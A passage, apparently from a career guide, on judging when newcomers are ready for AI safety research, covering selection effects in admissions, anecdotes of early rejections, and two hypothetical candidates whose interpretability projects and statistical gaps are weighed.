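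Coding ability may still matter, because the analysis could compare only people who had already got in, and most of them had done well on the test. If a test correlated 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admitted only the top 5 per cent by score, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.2. People with weaker scores may also have got in because they were stronger in other ways, which would lower the correlation further. In medical research training, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that admission measures didn't predict which graduates would end up in research-friendly workplaces after their postgraduate training, but they too could follow only people whom the programmes had accepted.

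Chan also writes that an organiser at a 2015 workshop told him he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and that OpenAI twice turned him down for internships without an interview. Beth Barnes, who was leading the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center when he wrote, spent most of a research internship stuck on what she thought was a problem with the algorithm. It was a simple bug she had introduced at the start, and she concluded that technical research wasn't for her. Both stories come from people who succeeded, so they show that a bad early signal can be wrong but not how often it is.

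Chan considers people's self-assessments the least reliable of all, because people see all their own failures but mostly others' successes, and whatever they do well feels easy to them. A later comment on the same post suggested that the problem had grown by late 2024, because more people wanted to enter the field while more mentors had gone back to their own research, so selectors relied more on rules of thumb.

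Five rejections from programmes that take one applicant in twenty are weak evidence that a newcomer isn't ready, but if three people who have read her code all say they can't follow her experiments, that is worth acting on. Rogers-Smith suggests asking people directly whether she is on track and making it easy for them to say no, for example by telling them how much it would help her to switch sooner to something she is better at.

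### Two candidates

Priya and Daniel are hypothetical newcomers. Priya has studied in the evenings for a year. She has certificates from two deep learning courses, has worked through a linear algebra textbook, and has done the transformer and interpretability topics in Hilton's curriculum. She can code a transformer and predict what will happen when she patches every position. She has only worked on questions from exercise sheets.

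She clearly shows the weakest sign, and she partly passes Schulman's test, since some of the exercises had known results. If her Python is strong, she meets the stated requirements of all the programmes above. But she has no work that a stranger could check, and nobody, including her, knows how she handles a confusing experimental result when there is no solution to look up. Another course wouldn't show her this. She should repeat the refusal experiment on a model the original researchers didn't use, spend as long looking for flaws in the result as she spent getting it, and publish what she finds within about four weeks. She could apply to programmes in the meantime.

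Daniel has spent three months on mini-projects and published one of them, with code. He claims to have found a direction for politeness in a small language model. His evidence is that steering with it made 14 of 20 replies more polite and 6 less polite. He has never studied statistics and can't explain what a basis is.

His write-up, which looks like the strongest sign of readiness, rests on weak evidence. If steering did nothing, and each reply were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 per cent of the time. He also never tried a random vector. Daniel can choose a question, finish a project and show it to other people, but he isn't ready to work without somebody who would ask about the controls. His gaps are narrow. He could learn enough about standard errors and bases in a few days each, then rerun the experiment with 200 prompts and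 several random vectors. If the effect disappears, he should publish the correction, which would be better evidence of readiness than the original claim.

A mentor with one place on a supervised project would probably do better to choose Daniel. The mentor can see what he lacks and can teach him most of it within weeks, whereas nobody has yet seen Priya work without instructions. One conversation could change that judgement, if he defends the 14 out of 20 instead of being curious about it. Neither has shown much evidence of being ready for an engineering post at a large laboratory. If Priya has also spent six years maintaining a large codebase at work, she is much closer to being ready for that post than Daniel is, and her lack of a research project would matter far less there.
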